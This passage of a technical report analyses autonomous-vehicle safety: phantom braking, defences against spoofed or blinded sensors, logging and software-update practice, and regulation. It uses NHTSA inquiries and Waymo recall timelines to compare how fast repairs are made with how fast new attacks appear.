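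NHTSA opened a larger inquiry into milder braking in February 2022, after 354 complaints about Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022 (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022). Drivers reported that the cars slowed suddenly on clear roads while adaptive cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was on. By the time NHTSA closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026, it had received 1,182 complaints and Tesla had received 25,731, from among 695,000 cars (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2026). The cars typically lost 10 to 20 miles per hour over one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA identified no crashes.

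This record suggests that partial slowing carries little crash risk. After allowing for duplicates, NHTSA counted about 25,900 incidents, with no crashes among them. If the incidents were independent, the crash rate would be below about 1 in 8,600. The true rate may be lower still, because drivers who crashed would probably have been more likely to complain than those who didn't.

The evidence doesn't cover a driverless car that stops. None of the Teslas came to a complete halt, and drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, which a passenger in a Cybercab can't do because it has no pedals.

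The inquiry also shows how hard it is to separate the effects of hardware and software. NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the company's change from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. Tesla released firmware aimed at the problem in February and March 2022. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The decline is consistent with the updates having worked, but complaints also rose and fell with recalls and press coverage. NHTSA closed the inquiry because the demonstrated hazard was low, but it expressly did not rule out a defect.

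### The false-activation tests in the US braking rule

In 2024, the US government adopted a rule that requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 miles per hour and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically for an imminent collision at up to 90 miles per hour with a vehicle and up to 45 with a pedestrian. The regulator expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year.

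The rule also addresses needless braking, but in less detail. In the 2023 proposal, the U.S. Department of Transportation named two false-activation tests. One uses a steel trench plate, which covers a hole during roadworks and can give a strong radar echo. In the other, called a pass-through test, the car drives through a gap between vehicles. NHTSA's final rule also includes procedures for testing false activation.

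Neither test involves a picture of a person, so a car could pass both and still brake for a projected pedestrian. The pedestrian tests are more relevant to a spoofing check, because a car could fail them if the check rejects the test dummy or delays braking. A team can use these tests to see whether the check rejects real objects by running every scenario, particularly those in the dark, with the check on and off.

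On 24 November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a proposal to move the deadline for major manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. Despite the title, the extension isn't final, and the public has 60 days to comment. In preliminary tests, cars from model year 2025 still struggled to avoid contact at high speed and in low light. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that a road-safety group called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. Harris and colleagues report that an industry lawsuit against the rule was on hold in April 2026.

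NHTSA has asked for data on false braking and on the dangers of unexpected braking, which could replace some of the invented costs in the model. Projections are most visible at night, when emergency braking already has difficulty with real pedestrians, so a spoofing check that rejects even a few more of those pedestrians would make the problem worse.

### When a sensor goes blind

A removal attack leaves no object to judge, so the rule based on *p* doesn't apply. The car may detect that a sensor has become unreliable without identifying the cause. Zhang and colleagues grade sensor errors by intensity, and the mildest are indistinguishable from ordinary faults. The car should therefore respond the same way to a laser, a dirty lens and a broken cable.

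The car first has to reduce its speed until it can stop within the distance that its remaining sensors cover. If that distance is *R*, the speed *v* has to satisfy

*vt* + *v*²/(2*b*) ≤ *R*,

where *t* is the reaction time and *b* the braking. With a reaction time of half a second and braking of 5 m/s², a car that can rely on its sensors for 30 metres may travel at 15 metres per second, or 34 miles per hour. If they cover only 15 metres, the limit falls to 22 miles per hour.

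Whether the car should continue at all depends on which sensors are left. Suppose an attack blinds the LiDAR, and there is a 50% chance that the attacker is hiding a real obstacle. In the earlier fusion example, the camera missed 2% of obstacles and the radar 5%. If their errors are independent, both miss the obstacle in 0.1% of cases. At a cost of 1,000 for hitting it, continuing has an expected cost of

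0.5 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 0.5.

If stopping in the lane carries a penalty of 1, continuing slowly is the better choice. At night, the camera might miss 10% of obstacles, which raises the penalty for continuing to 2.5, so the car should stop. With radar alone, the penalty for continuing is 25. A camera-only car doesn't even have radar, so if an attack blinds its forward cameras, it should stop unless its other cameras still cover the lane ahead.

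The best place to stop is outside the traffic lane, if the sensors on that side still work. The car should slow as gently as the visible distance allows, because a driver behind cannot know that it has lost a sensor.

### Stopping as the attacker's aim

A safe stop prevents a collision, but it also lets an attacker halt cars at will. The attacker may want to trap a passenger, block a junction or delay an ambulance behind the stopped car. If every blinded car stops in its lane, the attacker can do this without concealing the attack.

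Continuing slowly, where the remaining sensors permit it, deprives the attacker of much of this power. The LiDAR removal device from the road tests could track a car from up to 110 metres away. At 15 metres per second, a car covers that distance in just over seven seconds, whereas a car that stops in front of the device stays within its reach. The operator can program the car to recheck its sensors after a few seconds and move on at walking pace once they all show that the road is clear.

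A phantom can also hold a car in place. A car travelling at 18 miles per hour comes almost to a standstill in front of a projected pedestrian even if it slows gently. It must not drive on just because a fixed time has passed, since the figure on the asphalt could be a person who has collapsed. The car can move slightly to get a different view, and a staff member can check the camera images and authorise it to drive round the figure. Clearing one car takes perhaps a minute. If an attacker stops 50 cars at once, ten staff members would need five minutes to clear them, so the operator has to plan for the number of cars one attack could reach.

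Sending other cars along a different route limits the queue, but it lets the attacker close a street to the whole fleet with one projector. The operator should keep the diversion short and send someone to inspect the spot. That person can also photograph the projection before it disappears.

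## Releasing an update and checking that it holds

A photograph of a projected pedestrian shows engineers what the attacker did, but they need the car's own recording to find out why the car stopped. They then have to use what they learn to develop an update that doesn't create a new fault.

### From a suspicious stop to a new release

Work on an update starts when someone notices a suspicious event. A cluster of needless stops at one place is more informative than a single stop, which looks like an ordinary fault. Suppose cars brake needlessly on 1 in 1,000 passes through a typical junction. If 200 cars pass through a junction in one night, the probability that five of them brake needlessly by coincidence is about 1 in 450,000. A fleet that monitors 10,000 junctions would still see such a coincidence every six or seven weeks, so someone has to look at the images before the team treats the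 place as the scene of an attack.

The car also has to preserve the raw sensor data from the event, which it would otherwise overwrite. Engineers replay this recording through the same software version. If the software brakes again, they can delete only the figure from the camera frames and see whether the braking stops. If the replay doesn't reproduce the braking, the cause may be a hardware fault or the exact timing of the data, and the team has to restage the scene on a track.

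The team can make the repair by changing a rule or retraining a network. Changing a rule is quicker, and its effects are easier to predict. Retraining can cover phantoms that no rule describes, but it may alter any decision the network makes, including those about objects unrelated to the attack. In an emergency, the team should change a rule first and leave retraining to a later release.

The new version then has to pass the regression set and run in shadow mode before it controls any car. The team then releases it in stages, starting with a small part of the fleet. If 40 of 4,000 cars have the update and each classifies 1,000 objects a day, a version that wrongly rejects 1 real object in 10,000 will make about four such errors on the first day. At an error rate of 1 in 10 million, the same cars would make one error every 250 days on average. A staged release therefore catches frequent errors,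 and the team has to rely on shadow mode to find rare ones.

During the release, the team compares the updated cars with cars that don't have the update on the same streets and nights, because needless braking also varies with weather and traffic. If the updated cars do worse, the team rolls them back to the previous version, which restores the weakness that the update was meant to remove. The team can limit this problem by designing each new spoofing check so that it can be switched off separately, leaving the rest of the release in place, and by keeping cars away from the site of the attack until a better version is ready.

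### What the car has to record

If a car saves only its final list of objects, its log will show a projected pedestrian as a real one and the decision to brake as correct. To recognise the phantom afterwards, the team needs the data the car used to produce that list.

| Recorded data | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Unprocessed camera frames, with each HDR exposure kept separately | Asphalt showing through a projection; pulsed light that brightens only some exposures |
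| LiDAR points with the strength and timing of the echoes | The weak echoes of a mirror phantom; false points that don't match the sensor's pulses |
| Radar echoes, including those the software discarded | Whether anything solid was there |
| Each sensor's detections before fusion, with the checks' scores | Which sensor reported the object, and how close a check came to rejecting it |
| The object or rule that triggered the braking | Whether the phantom caused the stop |
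| Speed, position and a common clock for all sensors | The movement needed to recalculate the figure's height |
| Versions of the software, map and sensor calibration | The exact conditions for a replay |
| Questions to remote staff and their answers | Mistakes made outside the car |

The recording should continue after the car has passed the spot, because the side and rear cameras see the surface from other angles.

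Removal attacks need a different trigger, since the car may not brake and there may be no detected object to save. One possible trigger is a late detection. If the detector normally finds people at 60 metres but first finds a pedestrian on an open road at 15, the car should save the preceding seconds of data. The recording may show an attack, or just someone stepping out from behind a van. A sudden loss of LiDAR points over part of the view should also trigger a save.

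Cars can't store all the data their sensors produce. One 17-megapixel camera running at 30 frames per second, with 12 bits per pixel, produces 765 megabytes a second. Thirty seconds of footage is 23 gigabytes, which would take about an hour to send over a mobile connection of 50 megabits per second. The car can immediately send a few compressed frames, so that staff can decide whether the event matters, and transfer the full recording at the depot. Staff still need the full recording because compression can remove the faint surface texture that distinguishes a projection from a person.

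### What the rules require

UN Regulation 155, which applies in the European Union, Japan and several other markets, requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life. They must monitor vehicles in service, respond to attacks within a reasonable time, and report to the approval authority at least once a year. The regulation does not set a fixed deadline for repairs.

Its list of threats includes manipulating the information that a sensor collects, for example by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. Sending false laser pulses into a LiDAR seems to fit this description. A projected pedestrian fits less clearly, because the camera's measurement is correct. A manufacturer would be sensible to include both attacks in its threat analysis, since the harm is the same.

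UN Regulation 156 covers software updates, whatever their purpose. A manufacturer must identify which approved functions an update affects, and a change to one of them may need the approval authority's agreement before release. The vehicle must also be able to restore its earlier software or reach a safe state if an installation fails. These requirements can slow an urgent fix, but they force the manufacturer to track which version runs on which car.

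In the United States, a company can install an update without prior federal approval. Once it decides that a safety defect exists, it must report the defect to NHTSA within five working days, but it has no fixed deadline for finishing the repair. Waymo decided on its freeway recall on June 8, 2026, and NHTSA recorded the company's report on June 12. A company can begin a recall before it has a remedy, but it must then describe the remedy in an amended report, as NHTSA told Waymo after a recall over flooded roads.

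The legal test for a recall in the US is an unreasonable risk to safety, so the process doesn't depend on whether spoofing counts as cybersecurity. Fiat Chrysler, for instance, recalled 1.4 million vehicles in 2015 after researchers took control of a Jeep through its internet connection.

| Rule | Effect on speed | Is spoofed sensor input a cybersecurity matter? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Response within a reasonable time; yearly report | Probably for false signals sent into a sensor; unclear for pictures in the scene |
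| UN Regulation 156 | No repair deadline; some updates need agreement first | The question doesn't arise, because the rule covers all updates |
| UN draft regulation on automated driving systems, scheduled for adoption in June 2026 | Continuous monitoring of safety in service | A phantom would be a safety hazard under either label |
| Chinese standards GB 44495 and GB 44496, for new vehicle types from January 2026 | Managed and traceable updates | Unclear; the cybersecurity standard concentrates on connections, software and data |
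| US recall process | Report within five working days of finding a defect | The question doesn't arise, because the test is the safety risk |

None of these rules would prevent a manufacturer from restricting where its cars drive while it investigates.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's recalls are the best public evidence of how quickly a company can repair a driverless fleet, though none of them concerns spoofing. Waymo owns all the affected cars and installs the software itself, so the dates it gives NHTSA show how fast repairs can go when no separate owner has to agree to them.

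An update caused the school-bus fault. According to Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts the behaviour of other road users. The software then sometimes calculated that a Waymo waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The software already had a rule against blocking buses, but the new predictions made that rule harmful.

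Waymo found the first known case, from 22 September, through its own monitoring. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that the agency learned of the problem from the press. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, by which time Waymo's engineers were analysing a rise in such events. On 30 October, an internal committee approved an urgent fix outside the normal release schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The whole process took eight weeks, including 12 days for installation.

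Finding out whether the fix worked took much longer. Waymo believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers did, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), but the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November. Some of these may have involved cars still waiting for the update. Topka emailed Waymo on NHTSA's behalf on 24 November (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025) to ask whether the company had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district wanted.

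A later incident had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, an updated Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote employee in Michigan to say whether the bus had active signals. The employee answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were out. This account is preliminary and comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Retraining the car's detector would not necessarily have prevented the mistake, because the car had already stopped. Remote staff could make the same kind of mistake in a fleet that lets them authorise cars to drive round suspected phantoms.

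In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the remedy had failed. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

Both statements can be true. Installation ended eight weeks after the first known case, and the following year had roughly 35 school weeks. If the incident rate and fleet size had stayed the same, about 81% of the incidents would have occurred after the update. A majority of incidents occurring after the update is therefore compatible with a partial improvement, although a complete fix would have prevented all of them.

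The citations suggest that the improvement was real. Waymo listed 12 related citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025, or about 1.7 a week. At that rate, it would have received more than 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks between April and early November 2026. But the police don't catch every violation, and the first known case produced no citation. Waymo may have made further changes during the winter, so the November update may not have caused the drop.

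Even when a fix works, confirming it takes time. If citations came at 1.7 a week before the fix, the team needs about 18 school weeks without a citation to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate has fallen by at least 90%. That is more than twice as long as Waymo took to find the fault, write the fix and install it.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

The freeway recall was similar, but this time Waymo restricted its cars first. Its chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) begins with six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April 2026, in which cars drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. Waymo limited freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

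The remedy made cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be inside one. Waymo also expanded the help that remote staff could give. It installed the software between 16 and 29 June and began resuming freeway service on 25 June.

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the next recall documents list eight new closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three Waymos entered a construction zone, and a day later another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

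California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars in the state, banned Waymo's cars from freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department pointed out that the construction zone incidents had occurred despite an earlier restriction and the corrective actions after May. Waymo can return once it shows that it has fixed the problem. The company also paused freeway service in its other markets.

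Waymo filed a second freeway recall on 19 November, covering 4,488 vehicles, but had not finished a remedy. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the company attributes the incidents to unusual circumstances and reports no collisions or injuries. In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, a spokesperson calls the recalls standard steps in testing and refining the technology.

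The dates in the documents suggest that no incidents occurred in the first 14 weeks after service resumed. If so, the June update would have looked like a success at that point, but eleven incidents followed within the next six weeks. Waymo had named at least 13 incidents in the 38 days before the May restriction, so 14 weeks without another would suggest, with 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen by at least 91%. But the earlier incidents fell on only three days, and cars that meet the same roadworks make the same mistake. Counting days with incidents instead of cars lowers the figure to 61%. Both calculations also assume that the roads and the cars' routes stayed the same.

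The June software may not have failed at the task Waymo designed it for. A line of police cars slowing traffic is not a construction zone, and the new incidents may involve layouts that the spring recordings didn't contain. An adaptive attacker would deliberately look for such variations, so after an update that protects against a known projection, testers should change the figure, its position and the surface before the team considers the problem solved.

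### Hand signals and floods

In a third fault, a Waymo moved off after losing sight of a police officer who had stopped it. The officer waved the car to a stop at a junction on 8 May 2026, and cross traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies, a car-enthusiast site, in its summary of the recall filing. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces what is probably the report of this crash, though the exact day is missing. It gives a speed of 8 miles per hour, with property damage and no reported injuries.

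Waymo began installing an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, 26 weeks after the crash. AutoSpies attributes the late recall notice partly to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how driverless cars should respond to officers. The update is too recent to judge how well it holds.

A removal attack could create the same situation by hiding the officer from the sensors. Software that treats an instruction to stop as valid until someone cancels it would help in both cases. The team would also have to test this change against false instructions, since a projected officer could keep a car stopped after the projection ends.

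Waymo's fastest response followed an incident on 20 April 2026, when an empty car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how Waymo used map changes and weather rules the same day to keep its cars away from faster roads that might flood. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall. The restriction didn't cover every case. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May after cars entered flooded streets.

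### Repair times beside attack times

The table sets Waymo's repairs beside the published sequence of LiDAR attacks and defences.

| Starting point | What followed | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded road, 20 April 2026 | Restricted operating area | Same day |
| First known school-bus case, 22 September 2025 | Fix on every affected car, 17 November | 8 weeks |
| School-bus fix complete | Federal inquiry into whether it worked, November 2026 | Almost 12 months |
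| First freeway events in the recall, 11 April 2026 | Fix on every affected car, 29 June | 11 weeks |
| Freeway service resumed, 25 June 2026 | New incidents, from October | At least 14 weeks |
| Hand-signal crash, 8 May 2026 | Update complete, 6 November | 26 weeks |
| Study in which pulse fingerprinting resisted a removal attack, March 2023 | Adaptive attack on fingerprinting, February 2024 | 11 months |
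| Adaptive attack on fingerprinting, February 2024 | Chip with a stronger fingerprint, tested indoors, October 2026 | 32 months |

On these figures, a fleet can repair a software fault in less time than researchers took to get around fingerprinting. If a new attack appeared every 11 months and each repair took eight weeks, cars would be exposed to a known attack about 17% of the time. If each repair took as long as the one for hand signals, they would be exposed 54% of the time. A 32-month repair would still be unfinished when the next attack appeared.

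The comparison favors the defenders in some ways. Repair times are measured only up to installation, but the school-bus and freeway incidents continued or returned afterwards. Publication dates also don't show when an attack first worked, and a malicious attacker has no reason to publish. On the other hand, Sato and colleagues warned LiDAR suppliers before publishing, so manufacturers had more time than the publication dates indicate.

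The 32 months ended with a laboratory chip, not a sensor on a car. Waymo began driverless operation with its sixth-generation sensors about two years after describing them. Installation would add more time. If workshops could refit 20 cars a day, a fleet of 4,488 would take 224 working days, or about 45 weeks, whereas an over-the-air update reached Waymo's fleet in about two weeks in both the school-bus and freeway recalls. Until they are refitted, cars have to rely on software checks, their other sensors and restrictions on where they drive.

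### Learning from faults and learning from attacks

Updates probably favour the operator over the attacker. The operator can use one car's recording of a projected pedestrian in Phoenix to improve every car in Austin, while the attacker has to bring equipment to each place. The operator can also keep its cars off a street within hours, before anyone understands the attack. Each time someone copies a known attack, the team gets more recordings. Things that cars misread by accident, such as the moon, don't change in response to a new check.

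One argument that attackers have the advantage is that defenders may get less data on a projection attack than Waymo had on its own faults. School buses carry cameras that film passing cars, the Austin district documented 19 incidents by late November 2025, and passengers and police saw Waymo's cars enter closed lanes. Even so, the repairs did not end the incidents. An attacker who projects a figure for a few seconds may leave only one recording. The attacker also needs only one variation that works, and can test it on a similar sensor in private.

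When attacks are rare, it is also almost impossible to confirm on the road that a repair works. A fleet that suffers one attack a year would need six years without one to show, at 95% confidence, that the rate had at least halved. Even then, the attacks might have ended only because the attacker stopped trying.

The team's testers can supply some of the missing data by staging the attack on a closed track after each release, with new variations each time. The testers know what they projected and when, unlike the victims of a real attack, so they can count every phantom the updated car accepts.
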